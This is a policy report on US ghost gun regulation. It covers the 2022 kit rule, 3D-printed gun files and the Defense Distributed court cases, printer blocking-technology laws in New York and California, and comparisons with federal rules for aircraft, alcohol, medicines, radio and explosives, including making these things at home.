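If the rule worked, police should eventually have found fewer ghost guns. The number they found nationally nearly doubled in 2021, rose by a third in 2022 and rose by about 7 per cent in 2023, the first full year under the rule. But growth had already slowed in 2022, when the rule was in force for only the last four months.

City figures looked better for the rule. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported, citing court documents, that ghost gun numbers had levelled off or fallen in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. But these figures only compare a few places with serious ghost gun problems before and after the rule, and numbers that have risen unusually fast often level off anyway. The Justice Department also said that production of miscellaneous gun parts had dropped by 36 per cent. Gun buying had fallen from its peak in 2020 and 2021,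 however, so manufacturers had reason to make fewer parts regardless of the rule.

California had required home makers to get serial numbers since 2018, but the ghost gun count in Los Angeles still more than doubled between 2020 and 2021. That suggests the requirement did little by itself while companies could still sell kits to people who ignored it. In June 2022 California banned the sale of unnumbered parts, and two months later the federal rule took effect. In 2023 Polymer80 agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit by the city and to stop selling unnumbered kits in California. Any of these changes could have reduced the supply, but they came so close together that a before-and-after count for the city can't show which of them did.

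Maryland banned the sale of frames without serial numbers from June 2022 and their possession from March 2023. Baltimore sued Polymer80, which settled in early 2024 for $1.2 million and agreed not to sell its products to Maryland residents.

The fall in crime since 2021 complicates all of these figures, because police who attend fewer shootings will seize fewer guns of every type. Ghost guns' share of seized guns is a better measure than their number, because a general fall in crime should reduce seizures of other guns too. But police were also getting better at recognising home-made guns, which would push the share up.

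Kits sold before August 2022 also remain in circulation. Police typically recover a gun with a serial number about three and a half years after its sale. Nobody can calculate that gap for a gun with no sales record, but if it is similar, many of the ghost guns counted in 2023 were sold before the rule existed. The rule's full effect might not appear until 2026 or later.

Researchers could test the federal rule by comparing states that had already banned unnumbered kits by August 2022, which had less to gain from it, with states that had no such law. If the share of ghost guns fell more in the second group after that date, the rule would be the most likely reason, since a national fall in crime should affect both groups. The study would need several years of figures from many police forces that record these guns in the same way. It would also have to allow for people who switched from buying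 kits to printing frames, because ATF counts printed and kit-built pistols in the same total.

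## Computer files for printing guns

A kit company has to make and ship a box for every customer, so when a court or a settlement stops the company, it stops that supply. A design file for a 3D printer only has to be posted once, and everyone who downloads it can pass on perfect copies for free. Deleting the original post doesn't remove those copies. Often there is no sale to record and no object to mark with a serial number. ATF's 2022 rule covers kits and some unfinished frames, but not a file by itself.

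A person who downloads a file still needs a printer, plastic and, for most designs, some metal parts. Printers have become much easier to get. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) gives a trade association's estimate that the number worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost a few hundred dollars. Police believe that the man who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. It is unclear how common printed guns are, since ATF doesn't count them separately.

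### The export case

In 2013 Defense Distributed, the Texas company that later won the August 2026 ruling against the kit rule, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within months, according to The Washington Times (2016), the State Department wrote to the company that it had violated the arms-export rules and had to take the files down. The company hadn't shipped anything abroad, but foreigners could download the files, so the department treated posting them as an export of technical data about weapons, which needs advance approval.

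The company removed the files, then sued in 2015. It argued that the demand was a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. The trial judge denied its request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let it publish while the case continued.

On 20 September 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the refusal of an injunction, in an opinion by Judge Davis (2016). The majority didn't decide whether the files were speech. According to Justia's summary, *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), the company failed to show either that its own injury outweighed the harm to the government or that an injunction wouldn't damage the public interest. Neither requirement depended on the strength of its legal argument.

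The majority's reasoning was that nobody can recall a file once it is published. If the court wrongly refused the injunction, the company would have to wait until the end of the case to publish. If the court wrongly granted it, the files "would remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016), and a later government victory would be worthless. This argument is strong for a file that nobody has seen, but weaker for files that the company had kept online for months before the letter arrived, because other people could already have copies.

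Judge Edith Jones dissented. Weinberg, in *An early look at how courts think about exporting*, notes that she examined the national-security claim instead of accepting it, and found it badly lacking. The full court then voted nine to five against rehearing the case, according to the order by Davis and Elrod. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented from that decision, calling the government's action a "content-based prior restraint". Her objection matters beyond guns, because any file posted online is permanent. If permanence were enough to justify a restraint, the government could hold back almost any disputed technical publication for as long as a lawsuit lasted.

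In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court not to take the case and cited two pending changes to the export rules. The Court declined in January 2018. That summer the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish and paying nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. The files went back online in late July, but several states sued, and within days Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the change. In 2019 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully because it hadn't properly explained its reversal.

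In 2020 the government moved most ordinary guns, and the technical data about them, from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's rules usually don't cover published information, but the department made an exception for gun files. Posting a file online requires a licence if the file is ready to load into a printer or computer-controlled mill to make a frame, a receiver or a complete gun. The exception doesn't cover drawings that still need work before a machine can use them. States challenged the transfer too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it.

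Export law governs transfers to foreigners, so it has little effect on an American who sends a file to another American. Defense Distributed resumed publishing files online in 2020 by screening visitors and refusing people outside the United States. Federal law left file sharing within the country alone, much as it does gunmaking at home, but some states restricted such sharing.

### New Jersey's ban

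In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for use by people in the state. According to Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company took the files down and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November.

That November the legislature made it a crime to print a gun, receiver, magazine or other component without being registered or licensed as a manufacturer under state law. The law also forbids distributing to an unlicensed person in New Jersey design files, or other code stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program" a printer to make those things. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) quotes the definition of "distribute", which includes publishing, sharing, displaying and advertising,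 "whether for pecuniary gain or not".

The law therefore depends on whether the person receiving the file has a licence. Unlike the Gun Control Act's licensing rule, it doesn't depend on whether the person sharing the file is in business. A hobbyist commits a serious crime if he emails an unlicensed friend in New Jersey the file for a receiver, even as a gift.

The company sued in Texas. A judge there sent the claims against New Jersey to a court in that state, and the Fifth Circuit later ruled that he shouldn't have. By then the New Jersey court had the case, and it refused three times to send it back. Partly for this reason, nearly eight years passed between the attorney general's letter and an appeals court's ruling on whether the files are speech.

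### The Third Circuit's test

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for the state and rejected the company's argument that all computer code is speech. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, distinguished between whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all and whether it protects that activity against a particular law, which depends on how good the government's reasons are. She held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that courts can't assume it does, because code also makes machines do things. Code with no expressive purpose or use isn't covered.

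Three older appeals decisions had seemed to favour the company. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit treated a professor's encryption program as expression, relying on evidence that cryptographers used such code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court later withdrew that opinion. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley*. It compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that instructions to a computer are never protected speech, that messages to a program's user sometimes are, and that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another.

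Krause rejected the comparison with music, since a score can't carry out a task merely because somebody has written it. She also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one.

Her opinion lists five things for courts to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or the machine-readable version called object code
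- how people use the code in practice
- who is communicating through it and with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

She didn't weight the factors or say how many a publisher needs. Judge O'Connor found the same sort of open-ended list too vague in ATF's kit rule, though her list guides courts and doesn't define a crime.

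The panel didn't apply the factors to the gun files because the company's complaint gave too little detail about them. The company listed file formats without identifying which files were designs and which were ready for a printer. It described some as "files concerning" the Liberator, which could have meant a history of the pistol, and New Jersey's law doesn't restrict that. It claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't explain what any of them expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, and it declined. So the Third Circuit didn't decide whether a printable gun file is speech.

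The company's other arguments also failed. It said that "may be used" was too vague, because a file useless to one programmer might be useful to another. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, which juries can decide. The panel didn't decide whether the Second Amendment protects a right to print guns, because nobody in the case claimed to have tried to print one and been stopped.

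### The petition to the Supreme Court

Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case. On 10 August, the company asked the Supreme Court to take it. New Jersey waived its right to reply, but the Court asked for a response on 24 September, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court doesn't normally take a case without a response, so the request suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief on 25 November, and the justices hadn't ruled on the petition by 2 December.

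The petition argues that the Third Circuit has broken with a consensus among appeals courts. The decision does conflict with *Junger*, whose reasoning Krause rejected by name. But the wider consensus is weaker than the petition suggests, because it relies on the Second Circuit's decision, which held that some uses of code aren't speech, and on a 2022 ruling from Washington, D.C., in a case where the government had conceded the point. The incomplete complaint may also discourage the justices from taking the case, since they would have to discuss the files in the abstract. They could instead take the case for its other question, about which court should have heard it, without deciding the one about code.

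According to the petition, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors on 27 February in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, a dispute over gun files, and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

### Duties on printer makers and file hosts

Some legislators are turning to regulating the machines instead of trying to control every copy of a file. New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026, as part of a budget act that also created crimes for printing guns, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Once the law takes effect, any 3D printer sold or delivered in the state must have "blocking technology". The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as software that checks each file before the printer starts and stops the job if the file would produce a gun or certain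 gun parts. The law also covers machines that cut material away, such as computer-controlled mills.

The state may assemble a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, to help companies build these filters. Because the library would contain many of the files the state wants to keep out of circulation, the law requires safeguards against leaks and misuse.

The sales ban may never start. A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and if it finds the technology unfeasible, the state need not write any rules until the group changes its mind. Otherwise the state has nine months to write them. Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate* says the ban begins a year after that, with a $5,000 penalty for each illegal sale. It also says that buyers with both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence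 could still buy an unfiltered printer if the state attorney general approves. A hobbyist without those licences could not, even to make only toys.

California's version began as a stricter bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) explains that, as of June 2026, the bill would have required manufacturers to attest that their printers had the filter and the state to publish a list of approved models. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports that the version the Assembly passed would also have made it a crime for owners to disable the filter. The legislature dropped all of these provisions before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

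The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published one that shows the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to set its own requirements, and the ban starts a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking. If one appeared just before that date, the ban might not start until mid-2032.

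Neither state has shown that the filter would work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna told the Associated Press that the technique is mature and ready for this use, but his company develops software for comparing shapes and has an obvious interest in saying so. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supports the laws but "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, adds that criminals can build their own printers from widely available equipment.

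The harder objection is that a printer is a general-purpose tool. People use printers to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, and a filter checks only the shape of an object. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol. Blocking the drill would stop an innocent user from printing it, but allowing it would give gun designers a shape to imitate. A stricter filter catches more guns only by blocking more harmless objects. *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (EFF, 2026) also warns of risks to privacy, since a filter that runs on a company's servers would need a copy of everything its customers print.

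Everytown's *Leading the Way* cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Supporters can argue for the filter even if it fails against someone who can redesign the part, because it might still stop a teenager who downloads a well-known file and presses print. But nobody has yet measured how well a filter works against either kind of user on printers in ordinary use, and millions of existing machines have no filter.

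File-sharing sites are a simpler target, because a site can check a file's title and description as well as its shape. In July 2025, after pressure from Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, the large design-sharing site Thingiverse agreed to find and remove gun files with automated detection. Its terms already banned them. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private site may remove what it likes, but it's less clear how hard officials may push it to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Thingiverse has no control over copies on other sites.

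California also relies on lawsuits. Its law already let public lawyers sue people who knowingly distribute gun-making code, with some exceptions. The August version of the California Legislature's *AB 1263* (2025) added printer-ready files to the definition of that code and let people harmed by a violation sue for damages. The bill became law that October.

### Speech or a product

All these laws raise the question of when publishing something that a machine executes is speech and when it is supplying a product. Krause drew on cases about navigation charts. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher wasn't liable as the maker of a defective product when readers fell ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because the book was thought and expression. It contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products and pilots rely on much as they rely on a compass.

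A printable file can be read as an explanation or used as a tool. An engineer might open it to see how someone solved a design problem, while someone else might load it into a printer without understanding it. The more people have to understand a file before they can use it, the stronger the publisher's claim to be speaking. A person who posts a file publicly serves both groups and usually can't tell them apart. The same difficulty would arise with other things that people publish for machines to run, including the weights of an AI model.

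The Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when a court should consider what the code does. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that the restricted use of the code is expressive, and if he can't, the state doesn't have to justify the law. In the Sixth Circuit, source code is speech from the start, and the state must show a good enough reason to restrict it, though the publisher can still lose at that stage. In the Second Circuit's 2001 case, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that he was communicating with other programmers, but it upheld the ban on posting the program because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

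## How other licensed industries treat companies and home makers

Federal law also governs companies that make aircraft, medicines, alcohol, explosives and radio equipment. In most of these industries a company's product has to satisfy a regulator, whereas ATF mainly vets the gun maker itself. People also make all these things at home, mostly under tighter limits than those on ordinary home-made guns.

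### No federal safety check on guns

No federal agency tests an ordinary American-made rifle or pistol before it goes on sale. ATF assesses imported guns because the 1968 Act allows imports only of guns suited to sporting purposes. It scores foreign handguns on features such as size, weight and safety devices. An American factory may make and sell a pistol that would fail this test. A few states have their own checks. California, for instance, generally lets shops sell a new handgun model only after a laboratory has tested whether it fires reliably and stays safe when dropped.

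The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek recalls of most household goods, has no power over guns. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 excludes any article that falls under the federal excise tax on guns and ammunition. In 1974 a Chicago group asked the Commission to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance. The Commission replied that it lacked the power, but a federal judge disagreed. In 1976 Congress prohibited the Commission from restricting the manufacture or sale of guns or ammunition.

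The 1972 Act also excludes aircraft, medicines and food, but other agencies oversee the safety of those products. No agency does the same for guns. In 2001 the Commission sued Daisy, a maker of BB guns, to force a recall of two models it considered defective, but it could not have brought the same case over a hunting rifle.

A gun maker that learns of a dangerous fault decides for itself whether to recall the gun. Many owners of the P320, a SIG Sauer pistol popular with police forces, have sued the company, claiming that it fired when nobody had pulled the trigger. SIG Sauer denies that this can happen. In 2017, after tests showed that the pistol could fire when dropped, the company offered owners a free modification, but no federal safety regulator could have required it to. In 2024 a Georgia jury awarded one injured owner $2.35 million.

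Nobody knows how many people faulty guns injure, since no agency has the job of counting them, but the number killed can't be very large. About 47,000 people in the United States died of gunshot wounds in 2023, nearly all in suicides and homicides. Accidental shootings killed roughly 500 people a year in the early 2020s, and most of those accidents probably involved a careless person and a gun that worked as intended. Requiring approval for gun designs would therefore prevent few deaths if regulators looked only for faults. It might prevent more if they also required features such as locks that stop children from firing a gun.

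### Approval of the product

A company that wants to mass-produce a light aeroplane needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get a type certificate, which covers the design, the company must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets federal safety standards. A production certificate covers the factory's system for making planes that match the design. Each finished plane then gets an airworthiness certificate. Since 2004 the FAA has allowed an easier route for some small planes, in which the company declares that the plane meets industry standards the FAA has accepted.

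Makers of new medicines face the most demanding review. They usually have to run trials in people and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. They must also register their factories every year and follow detailed manufacturing rules. Many non-prescription medicines don't need individual approval, because the FDA has already published the ingredients, doses and labels it accepts.

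The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), a Treasury agency that also collects the excise tax on guns, regulates alcohol companies. It screens applicants before they start business to keep out people likely to break the law, according to its *Annual Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It must also approve a drink's label before the company sells the drink across state lines. For some drinks, according to TTB's *Which Alcohol Beverages Require Formula Approval?*, the bureau evaluates the ingredients and production process before the company may make the product, and sometimes tests a sample in its laboratory.

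These reviews mostly concern tax and honest labelling. TTB doesn't weigh a whiskey's health risks against its benefits, as the FDA would with a medicine. TTB's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* sets a standard of 75 days for a new permit and 15 days for a label or formula. In fiscal 2025 the bureau met these standards for 82 per cent of permit applications and 92 per cent of label and formula applications. Applicants cause some of the delay, since 63 per cent of permit applications and 31 per cent of label and formula applications contained errors when first submitted. A brewer goes through label review for each new beer he sells across state lines, while a licensed gun maker can bring out a new rifle without asking ATF.

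The rules for radio equipment are almost the reverse of those for guns. Nobody needs a federal licence to manufacture a radio, but most transmitters must be certified before anyone may sell them. A private body recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews the test results and issues the certificate. For devices that give off radio noise only as a side effect, such as many computers, the company can usually arrange the tests and declare compliance itself.

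Explosives are the closest comparison to guns, and ATF licenses the makers of both. ATF doesn't approve explosive designs, but a company can't ship a new explosive until the Transportation Department has classified it, normally after a laboratory examination. ATF requires companies to store explosives in locked, sturdy magazines at set distances from homes and roads, and it runs background checks on employees who handle them. Licensed gun makers have no comparable federal storage standard.

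### Inspections

Congress requires ATF to inspect explosives businesses a minimum number of times but limits how many times it can inspect gun businesses. None of the other regulators described here has a similar limit.

The FDA used to have to inspect drug factories every two years. Since 2012 it has chosen which ones to inspect according to risk, and it often inspects a factory before approving a drug to be made there. The FAA audits aircraft makers but leaves much of the detailed checking to engineers the companies employ. Congress tightened that arrangement in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Extensive approval rules had not prevented the crashes, partly because the FAA relied on Boeing for information about a new flight-control system.

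TTB can audit alcohol companies at any time. According to a TTB presentation for permit holders, it doesn't have to notify them beforehand, although it usually does for a full audit. It also buys drinks in shops and tests whether they match their labels. It has few people for this work, with the equivalent of 502 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and funding for 443 in 2026. Meanwhile, the number of businesses that pay taxes to TTB has grown by nearly 30 per cent in five years, to almost 44,000.

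Distillers face the most intrusive rules. According to the Justice Department's petition in a pending Supreme Court case, the statutes require a distiller to give revenue officers any keys they need and allow the officers to enter "as well by night as by day". At the other extreme, the FCC requires private certifying bodies to retest a sample of the products they have approved, but doesn't routinely inspect radio factories.

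### Lawsuits over harm

In 2005 Congress protected gun companies from many lawsuits. Cities had been suing the industry since 1998 to recover the cost of policing and medical care. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks civil suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over harm that results from someone else's criminal or unlawful use of a gun. A suit can still go ahead if:

- a defect in the gun caused the harm while someone was using it as intended or in a foreseeable way, unless the shooting was itself a deliberate crime
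- the company knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns, and this was a direct cause of the harm
- a seller supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it, or was negligent because it broke a safety law
- the company broke a contract or warranty
- a court has convicted the person who supplied the gun of doing so knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime
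- the U.S. Attorney General brings the case to enforce the federal gun statutes.

Most of the argument has been about the exception for companies that break sales or marketing laws. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 claimed that Remington's rifle advertising violated Connecticut's unfair trade law. The state's supreme court let the claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico invoked the same exception, accusing American manufacturers of helping dealers who supplied traffickers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies deliberately helped those dealers break the law. Several states, including New York, have passed marketing laws designed to fit the exception.

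Supporters of the 2005 Act say people shouldn't be able to sue a gun maker over a shooting, just as they shouldn't be able to sue a car maker over a drunk driver. Courts had already dismissed a number of the earlier cases on ordinary legal principles. Critics say the Act often ends a case before the victims' lawyers can see a company's internal documents, so nobody finds out what the company knew about where its guns were going. A manufacturer needs a federal licence to be protected, so a home maker who sells a gun can't rely on the Act.

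Congress and the courts have limited lawsuits in other industries too. Under a 1994 law, people generally cannot sue the maker of a small private plane over a crash more than 18 years after the plane was first delivered. Cessna had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits, and resumed after Congress passed the limit. Supreme Court decisions bar many claims against makers of generic drugs, which must copy the brand-name label. People injured by common vaccines must first apply to a federal compensation fund. Makers of alcohol rarely pay for harm done by drunk customers, though many states let victims sue a bar that served someone who was already drunk. Courts often hold blasting companies liable, however, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

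In the aircraft and drug cases, a federal agency had already approved the product, whereas gun makers got their protection without any such review. But people injured by a faulty gun can still sue, so it is an exaggeration to say that gun companies face neither safety rules nor lawsuits. Lawsuits over defects partly fill the role that regulators have for planes and medicines, although only after somebody has been hurt.

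### Aircraft built at home

An amateur may build and fly a plane without showing that its design meets the standards for factory-built ones. The central condition in the eCFR is that people who took on the project "solely for their own education or recreation" must have fabricated and assembled the major portion of the aircraft. *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, from the Experimental Aircraft Association, a body for amateur builders, explains this as doing 51 per cent of the work.

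Kits make the 51 per cent difficult to measure, because a builder who bolts together finished wings has done less than one who cut the ribs. In 2006 the FAA asked its advisory committee on amateur-built aircraft to define "fabrication" as distinct from "assembly", according to the FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee*. The agency now uses a checklist of tasks to judge whether a kit leaves enough for the buyer to do, and it publishes a list of kits it has evaluated. A builder may pay for some help, but the kit company's work counts against the same total. The FAA's *AC 20-27G*, an advisory document, gives a limit of less than 10 per cent for paid help.

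A pistol kit that a beginner can finish in 21 minutes would fail such a test. The FAA has a separate category for kits that leave the buyer with less to do, but it regulates the company more heavily, requiring it to hold a production certificate for the kit.

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, the builder must also give the agency documents including the plane's registration, a log of the building work, photographs or drawings, and a notarised statement that the plane is eligible. The FAA, or an examiner it appoints, inspects the plane before issuing an experimental certificate. The pilot must then test-fly the plane, usually for 25 or 40 hours, in an assigned area away from crowded places and without passengers. These limits loosen once he has shown that the plane can fly safely.

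Even then, he may not carry people or goods for payment, and he must tell passengers that the plane is experimental. EAA's *Aviation for Any Interest* adds that nobody may rent the plane out or use it for paid flight training. But the builder may sell it, and the regulations don't limit how many planes one person builds. Someone who built one plane after another for sale would find it hard to swear that he built them only for education or recreation.

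Very light single-seat aircraft, known as ultralights, need no certificate, and their pilots need no licence. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, and the rules limit its speed and fuel. People may fly ultralights only for sport or recreation and not over crowded areas. The FAA allows this because such a light machine can do little damage.

Amateur-built planes are more dangerous than factory-built ones, according to a 2012 study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In 2011 amateur-built planes made up nearly 10 per cent of the US general aviation fleet, which is mostly private planes, but had about 15 per cent of its accidents and 21 per cent of its fatal ones. An amateur-built plane was therefore more than twice as likely as another plane in the fleet to have a fatal accident that year. The gap per hour of flight was probably wider,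 because amateur builders tend to fly less. The type of flying doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because amateur-built planes also did worse than similar factory-built planes on similar flights.

The home-built planes seldom broke up in the air. Engine failures and loss of control were the most common problems, and accidents clustered in a plane's first flights and in new owners' first flights in a plane they had just bought. More than half of the 2011 accidents involved planes bought second-hand. The test period addresses the risk of a new plane but does little for a second owner, who did not build the plane and has not learned how it handles. In 2014 the FAA began letting a second qualified pilot join some test flights. The study's figures are now 15 years old, so the gap may have changed.

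### Beer and wine

Home brewing and winemaking are legal under written exemptions from federal tax. According to TTB's *Beer Production*, an adult may brew beer for personal or family use without paying tax, up to 100 gallons a year in a household with one adult and 200 gallons in a household with two or more. The adult must be at least 18, or older if the local age for buying beer is higher. TTB's *Wine for personal or family use* (2006) sets the same limits for wine.

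Two hundred gallons of beer is about 2,100 ordinary bottles, or nearly six a day, and a household may make that much wine as well. Home makers don't need a licence and don't have to report what they make. They may take their beer to a contest or tasting, but TTB's *Removal of Beer* forbids them to sell it or offer it for sale. Companies and associations can't use the exemption, and it doesn't override state or local law.

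### Spirits and the Supreme Court

The rules for spirits are different, even though a home distiller may start with the same wine or beer. TTB's *Home Distilling* says that federal law "strictly prohibits" people from producing spirits at home. Each offence can bring up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The ban covers even spirits for personal use, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. People may distil alcohol for fuel without paying tax, but TTB's *Distilled Spirits FAQs* says they must first get TTB's approval.

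The main statute bans distilleries in houses, in connected sheds or yards, on boats, and on premises where someone makes beer or wine. In its petition, the Justice Department attributes these limits on location to the history of the tax on spirits. Congress first taxed spirits in 1791, farmers rebelled in 1794, and people kept evading the tax for decades. Congress banned stills in homes in 1866, the same year the Treasury reported that people had hidden large numbers of small stills in attics and cellars. In 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped tax, and the next year Congress further restricted where people could put stills.

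The government therefore defends the ban as a way to collect money. *Could you soon make your own moonshine?* (Scribner, 2026) mentions that distilling can also cause fires and that badly made spirits can poison people. The petition doesn't rely on those dangers and gives no figures for fires or poisonings.

Scott McNutt, a Texas hobbyist, received a warning letter after TTB learned that he had bought a still or similar equipment. He and the Hobby Distillers Association sued over the ban in December 2023 and won in a Texas trial court the following July. On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit agreed with them. It held that the ban can't be a way of carrying out the tax, because it stops people from making spirits that the government could tax. The judges also feared that the government's argument would let Congress criminalise almost anything people do at home, on the ground that the activity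 might conceal something taxable.

Later that month, in *Ream v. Department of the Treasury*, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the ban. It found the reason for the ban almost self-evident, since stills at home are easy to hide and hard for officers to inspect. It didn't think its decision would allow a ban on baking bread at home, because bakers have no comparable history of evading tax. The two courts agreed that the power to tax doesn't authorise the ban by itself, but disagreed about whether the ban is a "necessary and proper" means of collecting the tax, the constitutional test for laws that help Congress use its other powers.

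The government has a good answer to the Fifth Circuit's main point. It argues that any condition on distilling, including the requirement to register a still, deters some people and so reduces what the government can tax. If that were enough to make a rule unconstitutional, few tax rules would survive. The hobbyists' best reply is that a person who registers can distil and pay the tax, while the location rule prevents anyone from distilling at home, even if they would pay the tax.

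The court order in McNutt's case protects him and the association's members. *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026), an alert from the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes the ban as unenforceable more broadly, throughout Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where the Fifth Circuit's decisions bind other federal courts. The ban remains in force elsewhere.

The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear the McNutt case and will probably rule by the summer of 2027. Scribner notes that if the hobbyists win, home distillers would still face federal rules on permits, registration and tax, and states could impose their own bans. TTB's rules require so much equipment and paperwork that few hobbyists could meet them unless the bureau simplified them.

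The case may matter to gun owners because Congress also wrote the National Firearms Act as a tax. But a government win wouldn't necessarily save the registration rules for silencers, because Congress has cut the tax on making a silencer to zero while it still taxes spirits.

### Radio, medicines and explosives at home

eCFR's *Home-built devices* lets a person build radio equipment without FCC authorisation if he makes five or fewer for personal use, doesn't market them and doesn't build them from a kit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Home-built devices* (2013) gives the reason, which is that an individual may not have the means to measure whether his device complies. The builder must follow good engineering practice and meet the technical standards as far as he can. If his device causes harmful interference, the FCC can tell him to switch it off. People who want to build more powerful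 transmitters can become licensed radio amateurs by passing an exam, after which they may generally operate equipment they have built without having it certified.

Drug law has no general exception for making medicine for oneself, but its main rules apply to drugs in interstate commerce or on sale, so they mostly don't cover a person who makes a remedy at home and takes it himself. As with home gun making, this freedom comes from the limits of the statute. Making a controlled drug without federal registration, however, is a crime even for personal use. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld applying this ban to two Californians who used locally grown cannabis as medicine under state law.

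The FDA concentrates on sellers. In 2017 it warned that selling do-it-yourself gene therapy kits for people to use on themselves was illegal. It also watches the size of an operation, and the history of pharmacies shows why. Pharmacists may mix a drug for an individual patient without FDA approval. The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, mixed drugs in bulk and shipped them around the country. In 2012 fungus in its steroid injections made about 750 people ill and killed more than 60. The next year Congress created a separate category for pharmacies that mix drugs in bulk, with FDA inspections and factory-style manufacturing standards.

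ATF doesn't require a licence from someone who makes explosives for personal use and not as a business. A quarry company that makes explosives for its own blasting needs one, because the statute's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that makes them "for his own use". Gun law has no such wording. People who make explosives for personal use must still obey the storage rules, and they generally can't transport explosives without a permit. They also need approval under the National Firearms Act before making a bomb, and many states have stricter rules.

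Congress also lets people buy up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder without a permit, for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique guns. ATF doesn't treat the separate ingredients of exploding targets as explosives until the buyer mixes them. ATF closed a similar gap for many gun kits in 2022, but it remains open for exploding targets. Large accidents tend to happen in industry, where the quantities are far greater. An explosion at a Tennessee plant in October 2025 killed 16 people.

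### The rules side by side

| Product | Permission for companies | Approval before sale | Federal safety standards | Routine inspections | Lawsuits against makers | Making it at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guns | ATF licence | None for American-made guns | Almost none, except that metal detectors must work on them | At most one a year, usually far fewer | Most suits over criminal misuse barred; suits over defects allowed | No licence or limit on number for personal use |
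| Light aircraft | FAA production certificate | Design and each plane | Detailed | Continuing audits | Most suits barred 18 years after delivery | Builder does the major part; certificate, test flights and no carrying people for hire |
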